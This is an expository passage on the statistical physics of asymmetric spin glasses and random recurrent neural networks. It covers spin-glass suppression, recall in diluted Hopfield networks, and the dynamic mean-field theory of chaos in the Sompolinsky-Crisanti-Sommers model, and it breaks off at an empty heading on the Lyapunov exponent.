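In *Irreversible spin glasses and neural networks*, Hertz, Grinstein and Solla (1987) used this kind of dynamics for networks of graded units with thermal noise. To solve the equations, they made each unit a vector with many components. When the number of components is very large, the length of each vector hardly fluctuates, and the nonlinear force on a unit becomes linear, with a strength that must be found self-consistently.

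In this approximation, arbitrarily small asymmetry suppresses the spin-glass phase. The memory states survive, and only their critical temperature falls. The three physicists had already argued in *Memory Networks with Asymmetric Bonds* (1986) that recall might improve if asymmetry makes the spin-glass states unstable, because the network can then no longer get stuck in them. The later paper suggested that recall might also become faster.

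Memories are much sturdier than spin-glass states because a signal holds each neuron in place, and a spin-glass state has no such signal. For a rough estimate, suppose a Hopfield network is in one of its stored patterns and we add independent random couplings of variance $\sigma^2/N$. The signal on each neuron is still 1, while the variance of the noise rises from the load $\alpha$ to $\alpha+\sigma^2$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the chance that a neuron flips in the first step rises from about 0.08% to 0.4%. The memory becomes less accurate, but the signal is still far stronger than the noise.

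In *Asymmetric neural networks and the process of learning*, Parisi (1986) argued that strong asymmetry may be crucial for learning. Iori and Marinari (1996), in *On the Stability of the Mean-Field Glass Broken Phase under Non-Hamiltonian Perturbations*, describe his proposal as a way to build memories that can be confused. This capacity for confusion can be useful because a symmetric network without noise always comes to rest, even if the input resembles nothing it has stored. Coming to rest therefore doesn't show that the network has recognised anything.

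### Noise from the other spins

Crisanti and Sompolinsky worked out the effect of asymmetry in detail in 1987. Iori and Marinari set out their model, in which the couplings are

$$J_{ij}=J^{S}_{ij}+k\,J^{A}_{ij},\qquad J^S_{ij}=J^S_{ji},\qquad J^A_{ij}=-J^A_{ji}.$$

Both parts are random with variance $1/[N(1+k^2)]$, so the total variance is $1/N$ for every $k$. The symmetry parameter is $\rho=(1-k^2)/(1+k^2)$. The couplings are symmetric at $k=0$ and independent at $k=1$. A value of $k=0.1$ gives $\rho\approx0.98$.

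In the single-spin equation, asymmetry weakens the memory term but not the noise from the other spins. The memory term then no longer balances all of this noise, even at high temperature, and the unbalanced part keeps disturbing the spins.

For ordinary soft spins the equation was too hard to solve with $k>0$. Crisanti and Sompolinsky therefore turned to the spherical model, whose single-spin equation is linear, here with spins that interact in pairs. If the system has reached a steady state, one can take Fourier transforms of $R$ and $C$ in time, which gives

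$$\frac1{\hat R(\omega)}=z-i\omega-\rho\hat R(\omega),\qquad \hat C(\omega)=\frac{2T\,|\hat R(\omega)|^2}{1-|\hat R(\omega)|^2}.$$

The constant $z$ is the restoring force that keeps $C(0)=1$. The total response to a steady field, $\chi=\hat R(0)$, grows as the system cools. In a frozen state, part of $C$ never decays. This requires the denominator of $\hat C$ to vanish at zero frequency, so $\chi$ must reach 1.

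For symmetric couplings this is possible. At $\chi=1$ the response has a square-root singularity, so $\hat C$ grows only like $1/\sqrt{|\omega|}$ near zero frequency, and the area under it is finite. Below $T=1$ this area accounts for only part of $C(0)=1$, and the rest is the frozen part, $q=1-T$.

With any asymmetry, the singularity in the response moves to $\chi=1/\sqrt\rho$, which is above 1. (Iori and Marinari print the inverse of this value, but their argument requires the larger one.) The response is then smooth at $\chi=1$, where $\hat C$ grows like $1/\omega^2$. The integral of $\hat C$ would be infinite, which contradicts $C(0)=1$. The response therefore stays below 1 at every temperature above zero, and the spins never freeze, however small $k$ is.

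### Why it still looks frozen

When $k$ is small, the system comes very close to freezing. The square-root behavior survives down to frequencies of about $k^4$, so thermal fluctuations take a time of about $k^{-4}$ to die away. At still lower frequencies the expansion is

$$1-|\hat R(\omega)|^2\approx2(1-\chi)+\frac{\omega^2}{4k^6}.$$

This makes $\hat C$ a narrow peak around zero. Its area must be close to $1-T$, the part of the correlation that would be frozen at $k=0$, and this condition fixes its width. The slow part of the correlation, and with it the noise that the spins generate themselves, then decays exponentially with the time constant

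$$\tau\approx\frac{1-T}{4T}\,k^{-6}.$$

At $T=0.5$ and $k=0.2$, the thermal fluctuations last about 600 time units and the internal noise about 3,900. When $k$ is halved to 0.1, the thermal fluctuations last 16 times as long, about 10,000 units, and the internal noise 64 times as long, about 250,000.

Between these two times, $C$ stays close to its plateau of 0.5. The field from the other spins changes so slowly that each spin responds to it as to a fixed random field, as in a frozen spin glass. The system would look like a spin glass if observed for 50,000 units, but after a few million it would have lost all memory of its earlier state, like a magnet above its transition temperature.

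This steady state is still not thermal equilibrium. Garcés and Levis (2026), in *Fluctuation-dissipation violations in mean-field non-reciprocal spin glasses*, show that in a steady state of the spherical model, the fluctuation-dissipation theorem holds only for $\rho=1$. For independent couplings they find

$$C(t)=e^{-Tt},\qquad R(t)=e^{-\sqrt{1+T^2}\,t}.$$

At $T=0.5$ a steady field of unit strength therefore produces a magnetisation of about 0.89, whereas the theorem would predict 2. The correlation decays exponentially and does not depend on the system's age, so aging does not explain the discrepancy.

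The symmetric version of the model has an unusually fragile spin-glass phase. Allahverdyan and Saakian point out that this phase is only marginally stable, so a weak disturbance can destroy it. Work from 1997 on found that some glassy behavior survives in models with deeper minima. The SK model's states are also marginal, but there are many more of them, and in Iori and Marinari's simulations the model's relaxation times did not follow the $k^{-6}$ law. Marinari and Stariolo write in *Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a 4D Spin Glass with Asymmetric Couplings* that neural network researchers considered the 1987 result relevant because spin-glass states are spurious memories. But without a spin-glass phase, the dynamics of asymmetric networks seemed trivial, and interest in them declined.

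### The spherical model at zero temperature

At $T=0$ the formula for $\tau$ gives infinity, and Crisanti and Sompolinsky found a completely frozen state for every $k$. Their calculation assumed that $C$ depends only on the difference between two times, which rules out aging. In *Zero-temperature dynamics of the spherical model with non-reciprocal interactions*, Stariolo and Metz (2025) solved the $T=0$ case without this assumption.

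They could do so because the equations are linear apart from the restoring force. The state is a sum of eigenvectors of the coupling matrix, and each component grows at a rate set by its eigenvalue while the restoring force rescales the whole state. For independent couplings and a random start, their result at long times simplifies to

$$C(t,t')\approx\exp\!\left[-\big(\sqrt t-\sqrt{t'}\big)^2\right].$$

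$C$ takes about 21 time units to fall to $1/e$ in a system of age 100, and about 201 in one of age 10,000. This relaxation time grows only as the square root of the age, whereas in the symmetric model it is proportional to the age. For any fixed age, the final decay is exponential when the couplings are neither fully symmetric nor fully antisymmetric. Letting the age go to infinity first gives the frozen state of 1987.

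If $\rho$ is negative, the correlation eventually oscillates as it decays, because the coupling matrix has eigenvalues with large imaginary parts. At $\rho=-0.5$ the oscillations begin when the elapsed time equals the age of the system, and their period is about 4.4 time units.

Stariolo and Metz suggest that the number of fixed points may explain the faster relaxation. Every eigenvector with a real eigenvalue is a fixed point of this model. A symmetric matrix has $N$ of them, but with asymmetry the number drops to the order of $\sqrt N$. For 10,000 spins, it falls from 10,000 to around 100. If the asymmetry shrinks as the system grows, so that $1-\rho$ is of order $1/N$, the number of fixed points stays proportional to $N$, and Stariolo and Metz expect slow dynamics to survive.

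### Two-state spins

Crisanti and Sompolinsky had suspected that the frozen state at zero temperature was peculiar to the spherical model. They tested this with two-state spins in *Dynamics of spin systems with randomly asymmetric bonds* (1988). When the couplings are independent, there is no memory term, and the field on each spin is simply Gaussian noise with covariance $C$. At $T=0$ each spin, whenever its turn comes, takes the sign of its field. The correlation between the signs of two Gaussian variables with correlation $C$ is $\frac2\pi\arcsin C$, and the steady state obeys

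$$\frac{d^2C}{dt^2}=C-\frac2\pi\arcsin C .$$

When $C$ is small, the right-hand side is about $0.36\,C$, so the correlation decays like $e^{-0.60t}$. If each spin updates once per unit of time on average, it loses most of its correlation with its past state after about two updates. The spins do not freeze, even without thermal noise.

Partly asymmetric couplings required simulation. At temperatures above zero, the correlation decayed to zero for every strength of asymmetry. At $T=0$ it decayed in much the same way before each run ended in a fixed point. Ending in a fixed point seems to contradict the theory, but the typical time to reach one grew exponentially with the number of spins. This time varied so much between samples that its logarithm followed a bell curve.

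Sompolinsky argued in his 1988 article that a finite network with random asymmetry may well have stable states, but that a large one will not reach them in any reasonable time and its motion is in effect chaotic. Stable states that a network cannot reach are useless as memories, so this undermines Hopfield's idea of recall as convergence to a stable state, at least if the asymmetry is random and contributes a finite fraction of each neuron's input.

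### Recall in a diluted network

Cutting connections at random also makes a Hopfield network asymmetric, because it can remove the connection from $i$ to $j$ and leave the one from $j$ to $i$. If a fraction $c$ of the connections survives, the signal in a stored pattern falls to $c$ and the variance of the noise falls to $c\alpha$. The one-step estimate therefore depends on $p/(cN)$, the number of patterns divided by the number of connections each neuron keeps.

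Derrida, Gardner and Zippelius (1987), in *An Exactly Solvable Asymmetric Neural Network Model*, took the cutting of connections to an extreme, leaving each neuron with an average of $K$ inputs, where $K$ is much smaller than $\log N$. The state of a neuron at time $t$ depends on the states of its $K$ inputs one step earlier, the inputs of those inputs before that, and so on back to the start. This tree of ancestors contains about $K^t$ neurons. As long as that number is much smaller than $\sqrt N$, almost all of them are different, so the inputs to a neuron are independent. The method fails with symmetric couplings because a neuron is an input to its own inputs and reappears in the tree after two steps.

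The overlap $m$ with a stored pattern then obeys a closed equation. If all neurons update together at zero temperature and $K$ is large, it is

$$m(t+1)=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{m(t)}{\sqrt{2\alpha}}\right),\qquad \alpha=\frac pK .$$

Unlike the equations of Amit and colleagues, this one describes how recall proceeds over time. At $\alpha=0.3$, an initial overlap of 0.2 grows to 0.29, 0.40, 0.53 and 0.67 in the next four steps, and finally to 0.90, where 5% of the neurons are wrong. Any positive initial overlap of order one leads to the same final value.

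Recall is possible if the slope of the right-hand side at $m=0$ exceeds 1, which gives a capacity of $\alpha_c=2/\pi\approx0.64$ patterns per connection. The capacity of Hopfield's symmetric network is 0.138, or twice that if each symmetric pair of couplings counts as a single stored number. Just below $\alpha_c$ the final overlap is about $\sqrt{3(\alpha_c-\alpha)}$, so it falls continuously to zero as $\alpha$ approaches $\alpha_c$. The symmetric network loses its memory suddenly because feedback amplifies the crosstalk, and the asymmetric network has no such feedback.

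Derrida and colleagues also solved the case of two stored patterns with overlap $Q$. The network can distinguish the patterns only if $\alpha<\frac2\pi(1-Q)^2$, but it retains some memory of them up to $\frac2\pi(1+Q)^2$. For $Q=0.3$ these limits are 0.31 and 1.08. Between them, the network settles equally close to both patterns.

### Chaos around a memory

The final overlap may be constant while individual neurons keep changing. To find out, Derrida and colleagues followed two slightly different starting states near the same pattern. If the two copies differ in a small fraction $d$ of their neurons, the fields on a typical neuron differ by an amount proportional to $\sqrt d$, and so does the fraction of neurons close enough to their threshold to respond differently. At zero temperature the calculation gives

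$$d(t+1)\approx\frac2\pi\,e^{-m^2/2\alpha}\sqrt{d(t)} .$$

For very small $d$ the square root is much larger than $d$, so the copies always move apart. At $\alpha=0.1$ they end up differing in about 2 neurons in 100,000, while about 80 in 100,000 differ from the stored pattern. The copies stay close to the memory and to each other but never become identical, which rules out a single stable state there. Derrida and colleagues left open whether there is one complicated attractor or a cluster of them.

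In Sompolinsky's general picture, a network with weak random asymmetry has separate chaotic trajectories, each confined to a small region around one memory. How much one can read out from such a network depends on how large the fluctuations are and how long one averages over them.

Learned asymmetry can behave differently. If a learning rule makes every stored pattern stable, as in Gardner's problem, the asymmetry it produces is correlated with the patterns. Near a memory, these correlations cancel the internal noise and the network comes to rest. Sompolinsky wrote that far from every memory, the asymmetry acts like an effective temperature and keeps the activity changing. Continued fluctuation is therefore a visible sign that recall has failed.

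## Dynamic mean-field theory of a random neural network, 1988

The work on asymmetric spins suggested that a large network with random asymmetric couplings keeps changing for a very long time. But most of those models also had thermal noise or a random update order, so it was hard to tell how much of the irregular motion came from the couplings. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, removed every outside source of randomness and still found a network that never settles. Their theory, which physicists call dynamic mean-field theory (DMFT), replaces the whole network with one neuron driven by Gaussian noise, whose statistics must match the neuron's own activity.

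### No temperature, no noise and no energy

The Sompolinsky-Crisanti-Sommers (SCS) model is the network of graded neurons

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt}=-h_i+\sum_{j=1}^NJ_{ij}\,S_j,\qquad S_j=\phi(gh_j),\qquad \phi(x)=\tanh x,$$

with independent couplings of mean zero and variance $1/N$, so $\rho=0$. The gain $g$ is the only parameter.

The silent state, with every $h_i=0$, is always a fixed point. Small deviations from it obey $dh_i/dt=-h_i+g\sum_jJ_{ij}h_j$. In a large network the eigenvalues of the coupling matrix evenly fill a disc of radius 1 in the complex plane, so all deviations die out if $g<1$ and some grow if $g>1$. This linear equation cannot describe what the network does once the deviations have grown large.

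The replica method could not be applied to the SCS model because the model has no energy function. Physicists had developed the alternative, the dynamical path integral, for systems with thermal noise, where one averages over many possible paths. The SCS model is deterministic, so each draw of the couplings and starting state allows only one path. Crisanti and Sompolinsky remark that path integrals are less common for deterministic systems, and that the method works well here because the chaotic activity itself produces fluctuations with steady statistics.

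The problem was also new for chaos theory. According to *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (2024), earlier studies of chaos in many dimensions dealt with systems such as billiards, which physicists usually study at equilibrium and which have no smooth transition from regular to chaotic motion. The SCS model is out of equilibrium and has such a transition. It provided the first demonstration that disorder in the connections can cause chaos.

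### Amari's equations of 1972

Mean-field equations for random neural networks are older than the SK model. Amari (1972), in *Characteristics of Random Nets of Analog Neuron-Like Elements*, derived equations for the large-scale state of a random network from two statistical parameters. He found that networks whose structure he called statistically symmetric have either one or two stable states, and gave explicit criteria for their stability.

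Amari relied on an assumption he called the local chaos hypothesis. In the version in *Stochastic firing rate models* (2010), the potentials of any two neurons in a large network are independent of each other and of the couplings, and all neurons in one population have the same distribution. "Chaos" here means statistical independence, not diverging trajectories. *Random Recurrent Neural Networks Dynamics* compares the hypothesis to Ludwig Boltzmann's 1872 assumption of "molecular chaos" among the particles of a gas.

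*A constructive mean field analysis of multi population neural networks* (2008) points out that this hypothesis leads to the same mean-field equations for the SCS model as the spin-glass method. The equations can therefore be obtained without the spin-glass method, but that method also works for symmetric couplings, where the local chaos hypothesis gives wrong results at low temperature. It can also determine which solution of the equations a large network follows. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) states that no other method was known to determine this. It credits Sompolinsky and colleagues with the first use of the spin-glass method on this kind of network, and with the first study of the case without noise or external input.

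### From $N$ neurons to one

The central limit theorem gives the quickest derivation. Call the input to neuron $i$ $\eta_i(t)=\sum_jJ_{ij}S_j(t)$, and suppose that the activities $S_j$ do not depend on the couplings into neuron $i$. The input is then a sum of very many small independent terms, so it is Gaussian with mean zero. Only products of a coupling with itself survive the average over the couplings, so the covariance of the input at two times is

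$$\overline{\eta_i(t)\eta_i(t')}=\frac1N\sum_jS_j(t)S_j(t')=C(t,t').$$

Two different neurons receive their inputs through different couplings, so their inputs are independent. Every neuron therefore behaves like a separate sample from a single equation:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-h+\eta(t),\qquad \langle\eta(t)\eta(t')\rangle=C(t,t')=\big\langle\phi(gh(t))\,\phi(gh(t'))\big\rangle .$$

The angle brackets denote an average over the paths of $\eta$, which is the deterministic activity of the other neurons. This activity acts like noise on a single neuron because it arrives through random couplings, so the equation resembles one for a particle in a noisy environment.

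The independence assumption is not quite true, because each neuron's activity feeds back to it through the others. For independent couplings, this feedback vanishes in a large network, as the reaction term does. Zou and Huang (2023) explain in *Introduction to dynamical mean-field theory of randomly connected neural networks* that the argument fails if $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ are correlated.

The path integral handles both cases. For a general symmetry parameter $\rho$, the CNS-2019 tutorial *Field Theory of Neural Networks* obtains the same one-neuron equation with the extra term $\rho\int R(t,t')\,\phi(gh(t'))\,dt'$. This is the memory term of spin-glass theory, and it vanishes at $\rho=0$.

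The remaining equation is much simpler than the nonlinear equation for a soft spin. It is linear in $h$, so $h$ is Gaussian because $\eta$ is. The only nonlinearity is in the condition that fixes $C$. It is enough to find one function, the correlation of the potential, $\Delta(t,t')=\langle h(t)h(t')\rangle$.

The theory must include the fluctuations of each neuron's input. Replacing the input by its average, which is zero, would give $dh/dt=-h$, and activity would decay to zero at every gain. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* calls equations of this type naive mean-field equations. They would be correct if the variance of the couplings shrank like $1/N^2$, because the fluctuations would then vanish.

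The four-page letter by Sompolinsky and colleagues gives only the main steps of their derivation. Schücker and colleagues reconstructed the rest in 2016, and *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) reports that Crisanti later confirmed that their reconstruction largely matched the original. In 2018, Crisanti and Sompolinsky published a full account, which expands on a manuscript they had left unpublished since 1988.

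### An equation for the correlation

To find $\Delta$, write the one-neuron equation at time $t$ and again at time $t'$, multiply the two and average over $\eta$:

$$\Big(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial t'}\Big)\Delta(t,t')=C(t,t').$$

Now assume that the network has been running for so long that it has forgotten its starting state. Then $\Delta$ depends only on the time lag $\tau=t-t'$. The two derivatives become $d/d\tau$ and $-d/d\tau$, which gives

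$$\Delta-\frac{d^2\Delta}{d\tau^2}=C(\Delta;\Delta_0),\qquad \Delta_0=\Delta(0).$$

The right-hand side is the average of $\phi(gx)\phi(gy)$ for two Gaussian variables $x$ and $y$, each with variance $\Delta_0$, whose covariance is $\Delta$. One can calculate it for any $\Delta$ and $\Delta_0$ without knowing anything else about the network. This reduces a problem with $N$ unknown functions to one differential equation, although the variance $\Delta_0$ in that equation is also unknown.

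### A particle in a potential

Sompolinsky and colleagues noticed that the equation has the form of Newton's law. Define

$$V(\Delta;\Delta_0)=-\frac{\Delta^2}2+\int_0^\Delta C(\Delta';\Delta_0)\,d\Delta',\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{d^2\Delta}{d\tau^2}=-\frac{\partial V}{\partial\Delta}.$$

A particle of unit mass in the potential $V$ moves in just this way if $\Delta$ is its position and the lag $\tau$ is time. The particle starts at $\Delta_0$. It starts at rest, because $\Delta(\tau)$ is the same for positive and negative lags and has no kink at zero. (White noise would add a kink. If its variance is $D$ per unit of time, Schücker and colleagues show that the particle starts with velocity $-D/2$.)

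The particle's energy, $\frac12(d\Delta/d\tau)^2+V$, is constant and equals its starting value $V(\Delta_0;\Delta_0)$. The particle is only an analogy, and the network itself has no energy function.

A correlation cannot exceed the variance, so only motions with $|\Delta(\tau)|\leq\Delta_0$ are acceptable. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so for $g<1$ and positive $\Delta$, $C$ is at most $g^2\Delta$, which is less than $\Delta$. The potential then slopes downward everywhere to the right of zero, and a particle released at any positive $\Delta_0$ runs off to infinity. The only acceptable solution is therefore $\Delta_0=0$, where the network is silent.

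For $g>1$ the potential can bend upward at larger $\Delta$. Near zero it is approximately

$$V\approx\big(-1+g^2\langle\phi'\rangle^2\big)\frac{\Delta^2}2,$$

where $\langle\phi'\rangle$ is the average slope $\phi'(gh)$ of the response when $h$ has variance $\Delta_0$. If $\Delta_0$ is small, most neurons work where tanh is steep, the bracket is positive, and the potential has a single well centred at zero. The particle then swings back and forth between $\Delta_0$ and $-\Delta_0$. If $\Delta_0$ is larger, more neurons are close to saturation and the average slope falls. The bracket becomes negative, which produces a hump at zero with a well on each side. The height of the hump is $V(0)=0$, so the sign of the energy determines whether the particle can cross it:

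| Energy $V(\Delta_0;\Delta_0)$ | Motion of the particle | Correlation $\Delta(\tau)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | Rests at the bottom of a well | Constant |
| Negative, above the lowest | Swings within one well | Periodic, always positive |
| Zero | Climbs the hump and never quite reaches the top | Decays to zero |
| Positive | Crosses the hump and swings between both sides | Periodic, changes sign |

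In the constant solution every neuron keeps a fixed potential. Setting $\Delta=\Delta_0$ in the equation gives

$$\Delta_0=\mathbb E_z\tanh^2\!\big(g\sqrt{\Delta_0}\,z\big),$$

which is the replica-symmetric equation of the SK model with $g$ in place of $1/T$. The reason is that in the cavity derivation, a spin is driven by a Gaussian field from which the effect of its own feedback has been subtracted. Independent couplings produce no such feedback, so a neuron's actual potential has the same statistics as the cavity field. The resemblance goes further. *Ergodicity Breaking and High-Dimensional Chaos in Random Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds that the phase diagram of the recurrent network closely parallels that of the SK model, though with important differences.

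The periodic solutions correspond to limit cycles, in which the network repeatedly returns to the same state. In the decaying solution, the network's state gradually becomes uncorrelated with its earlier state, as one would expect if the network is chaotic.

This solution must have energy zero because of where it ends. As $\tau$ grows, the particle has to come to rest at $\Delta=0$, where its velocity and its potential energy are both zero. Since the energy never changes, it must have been zero at the start as well, when the particle was at rest at $\Delta_0$. The variance therefore satisfies

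$$V(\Delta_0;\Delta_0)=0,$$

an ordinary equation that one can solve numerically for each $g$. With slightly less energy, the particle would turn back before it reached the top of the hump, and with slightly more it would pass over to the other side.

The condition depends on the symmetry of tanh. If a response function lacks this symmetry, a neuron's long-time average input is generally not zero. *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* (2015) shows that $\Delta(\tau)$ then decays to a positive value, the variance of these average inputs across the population. The particle comes to rest on a hilltop away from zero, and one must also calculate its energy.

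### Just above $g=1$

For $g=1+\varepsilon$ with small $\varepsilon$ the activity is weak, and one can find the decaying solution by hand. First expand $C$ in powers of $\Delta$. Each derivative of a Gaussian average with respect to the covariance puts one more derivative on both functions, so

$$C=g^2\langle\phi'\rangle^2\Delta+\frac{g^6}{6}\langle\phi'''\rangle^2\Delta^3+\dots$$

The even powers vanish because tanh is odd. The average slope is $\langle\phi'\rangle=1-g^2\Delta_0+2g^4\Delta_0^2-\dots$, and $\phi'''(0)=-2$. Integrating gives the potential to fourth order:

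$$V\approx\big(g^2-1-2g^4\Delta_0+5g^6\Delta_0^2\big)\frac{\Delta^2}2+g^6\frac{\Delta^4}6 .$$

Next set $\Delta=\Delta_0$ and $V=0$. The largest terms are $2\varepsilon-2\Delta_0$, so the variance is $\Delta_0\approx\varepsilon$. The next order gives

$$\Delta_0\approx\varepsilon-\tfrac56\varepsilon^2 .$$

(Crisanti and Sompolinsky print $\varepsilon-\frac43\varepsilon^2$. With that value the potential would have no hump at zero, which contradicts the potential they go on to use.) This correction matters even though it is small. In the coefficient of $\Delta^2$ the terms of order $\varepsilon$ cancel, and the terms of order $\varepsilon^2$ determine the shape of the hump. The result is

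$$V\approx-\frac{\varepsilon^2}6\Delta^2+\frac16\Delta^4 .$$

With zero energy, the velocity obeys $(d\Delta/d\tau)^2=-2V=\frac13\Delta^2(\varepsilon^2-\Delta^2)$. The solution that starts at rest at $\Delta=\varepsilon$ is

$$\Delta(\tau)\approx\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sech}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\tau}{\sqrt3}\right),\qquad \mathrm{sech}\,x=\frac{2}{e^x+e^{-x}} .$$

At long lags the correlation decays exponentially with time constant $\sqrt3/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ the variance is about 0.1 (0.092 with the correction), and the decay time is about 17 neuron time constants. The estimate of the decay time is less accurate than that of the variance at this distance from the transition. Using the exact curvature of the hump instead of its expansion gives a decay time of about 20 neuron time constants.

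Without input, a single neuron's potential decays in one time constant, so most of this persistence comes from the network. Just above the transition, the input through the couplings almost balances the leak, so the activity changes very slowly. As $g$ decreases to 1, the variance goes to zero and the decay time goes to infinity. At $g=1.01$, the formula gives a variance of only 0.01 but a decay time of about 170.

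The SK model behaves similarly at its transition, where $q\approx1-T$ and the relaxation time diverges. But the SK spins freeze below the transition, whereas activity in the SCS network keeps fluctuating above its transition.

This gradual onset depends on tanh being steepest at zero. Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, studied other odd response functions that level off at large input. If the slope has a local minimum at zero, so that $\phi'''(0)>0$, the transition to chaos is abrupt. In the expansion, the average slope rises as the activity grows from zero, which strengthens the activity further. There is no small $\Delta_0$ at which growth and leak balance just above $g=1$, so the activity jumps to a finite size.

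At the opposite extreme, very high gain, each neuron acts as a switch. The equation becomes

$$\frac{d^2\Delta}{d\tau^2}=\Delta-\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{\Delta}{\Delta_0},$$

with the same arcsine as for two-state spins. The zero-energy condition gives $\Delta_0=2(1-2/\pi)\approx0.73$, and the decay time is about 2.8. Long memory therefore exists only near the transition.

### Comparison with simulations

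Schücker and colleagues simulated a network of 5,000 neurons at $g=2$, without noise. They also solved the zero-energy condition numerically and integrated the particle's motion. The resulting correlation closely matches the one in the simulated network. In the units used here, the variance is $\Delta_0\approx0.48$, and the curvature of the hump gives a decay time of about 4.4. The sech formula predicts a variance of 1 and a decay time of 1.7, so it is too inaccurate to use this far from the transition.

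*Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* (2026) examines a related network of 4,000 neurons driven by noise with its own correlation time. It takes the correlation of the neurons' output, $C$, from the simulation and uses the theory to calculate the correlation of the potentials, $\Delta$. This tests the step from $C$ to $\Delta$ separately from the self-consistency condition. The first terms of the theory already capture the main features of the decay. The simulations also show that the couplings can produce memory much longer than that of the noise, especially when the response is close to linear.

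The theory is harder to test close to $g=1$, because only a few directions in the space of network states are unstable there. A direction grows if its eigenvalue of the coupling matrix has a real part above $1/g$, and at $g=1.1$ only about 1.6% of the eigenvalues do. That gives about 80 growing directions in a network of 5,000 neurons but only one or two in a network of 100, which is too few to average over. A network that small can also easily settle at a fixed point or in a limit cycle.

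The CNS-2019 tutorial describes a mixed region around the transition in finite networks, where the same gain can produce a fixed point, a limit cycle or chaos, depending on the random couplings and the starting state. The transition is sharp at $g=1$ only in the limit of an infinite network.

### Too many solutions

For every $g>1$, the equation for $\Delta$ has infinitely many acceptable solutions. At $g=1.1$, each variance between zero and about 0.093 gives one solution. The constant solution has the largest variance, and the decaying solution, at 0.092, is less than 2% below it. All the others are periodic. Sompolinsky and colleagues predicted chaos, so they needed a reason to choose the decaying solution.

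The path integral does not immediately provide a criterion for choosing among the solutions. Each solution is a saddle point of the integral, and Crisanti and Sompolinsky found that none of these saddle points is unstable in the theory of a single network. A little external noise would favour the decaying solution, because noise destroys long-lasting correlations, but the SCS model has no noise.

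The response function does not help either. A small push to a neuron changes $h$ by an amount that decays like $e^{-(t-t')}$, and the one-neuron equation has no memory term to prolong the effect. The average response is therefore

$$R(t,t')=g\langle\phi'\rangle\,e^{-(t-t')}$$

whichever solution is correct. At $g=1.1$ it fades in one time constant, while the correlation of the decaying solution lasts about 20. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem cannot hold at any temperature here, because it would require $R$ to be proportional to the slope of $C$, which is zero at zero lag, exactly where $R$ is largest.

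This rapidly fading average would be the same even if the push eventually changed the activity of the whole network. The push reaches other neurons and later returns to the first through couplings with random signs, so its effects cancel in the average. To find out whether a disturbance grows, one must average the square of the response, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

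## Detecting chaos with two copies of a network, from 1988

Two copies of the SCS network with the same couplings make it possible to average the square of the network's response to a small push. If a push to neuron $j$ changes neuron $i$ by $\chi_{ij}$ in each copy, the product of the two changes is $\chi_{ij}^2$. This is never negative, so its average over the couplings shows whether the push dies out or spreads. Equivalently, one can start the copies in almost identical states and follow the distance between them.

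Crisanti and Sompolinsky described the two-copy test in their 2018 account of the 1988 work. The test singles out the decaying solution from the infinitely many solutions of the mean-field equation and shows that this solution is chaotic.

### Stable in one copy, unstable between two

The input to a neuron in copy 1 and the input to the same neuron in copy 2 pass through the same couplings, so they are correlated:

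$$\langle\eta^1(t)\eta^2(t')\rangle=\big\langle\phi(gh^1(t))\,\phi(gh^2(t'))\big\rangle .$$

The correlation between the copies, $\Delta_{12}(t,t')=\langle h^1(t)h^2(t')\rangle$, therefore obeys the same equation as the correlation within one copy:

$$\Big(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial t'}\Big)\Delta_{12}=C(\Delta_{12};\Delta_0).$$

The mean squared distance per neuron is $2[\Delta_0-\Delta_{12}(t,t)]$. Copies that start identical stay identical, with $\Delta_{12}=\Delta(t-t')$. If they differ slightly, $\Delta_{12}=\Delta(t-t')-k(t,t')$ with a small $k$, and expanding the equation gives

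$$\Big(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial t'}\Big)k=g^2\big\langle\phi'(gh(t))\,\phi'(gh(t'))\big\rangle\,k .$$

In the static solution every potential is constant, so the average on the right is simply $\langle\phi'^2\rangle$. Trying $k=e^{\lambda(t+t')}$ gives $(1+\lambda)^2=g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle$. The squared distance then changes like $e^{2\lambda t}$ and the distance itself like $e^{\lambda t}$, so the copies separate if

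$$1-g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle<0 .$$

For $g<1$ the only static solution is the silent state, where $\phi'=1$ and the expression equals $1-g^2>0$. For $g>1$ the expression is negative in both the silent state and the static solution with $\Delta_0>0$.

The same test within one copy gives a different result. Changing a copy's activity also changes its variance $\Delta_0$, so the deciding quantity becomes $1-g^2\langle\phi'^2+\phi\phi''\rangle$. For tanh, the extra term $\phi\phi''$ is never positive, because stronger activity pushes neurons towards saturation, which stabilizes the variance. For $g=1+\varepsilon$ with small $\varepsilon$, the one-copy quantity is about $+2\varepsilon$ and the two-copy quantity about $-\frac43\varepsilon^2$. In a one-copy theory, the fixed point therefore appears stable at every gain.

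### The de Almeida-Thouless condition again

The static solution with $\Delta_0>0$ obeys the replica-symmetric equation of the SK model with $g=\beta$, so $\Delta_0=q$. The slope of tanh is $\mathrm{sech}^2$, which gives

$$1-g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle=1-\beta^2\,\mathbb E_z\,\mathrm{sech}^4(\beta\sqrt q\,z).$$

The sign of this same expression determines whether the replica-symmetric solution of the SK model is stable. The one-copy quantity also corresponds to a second eigenvalue in that model, which stays positive at every temperature. The expressions match because, in both systems, each pass through the random couplings multiplies the mean squared difference between copies by the same factor.

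Once the difference has grown, the outcome depends on the symmetry of the couplings. The magnet has an energy function, so its spins still freeze, but two copies may freeze in different states, and their overlap can take a range of values.

The sign change that indicates many frozen states in the magnet indicates chaos in the SCS network. The network has no energy function to stop the growth, so the copies drift apart until they are unrelated. In the decaying solution, $\Delta_{12}=0$ is stable because a weak correlation between unrelated copies shrinks at the rate $1-g\langle\phi'\rangle$, which is positive. Two copies with different random starts therefore end with a single overlap value, zero.

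### The Lyapunov exponent

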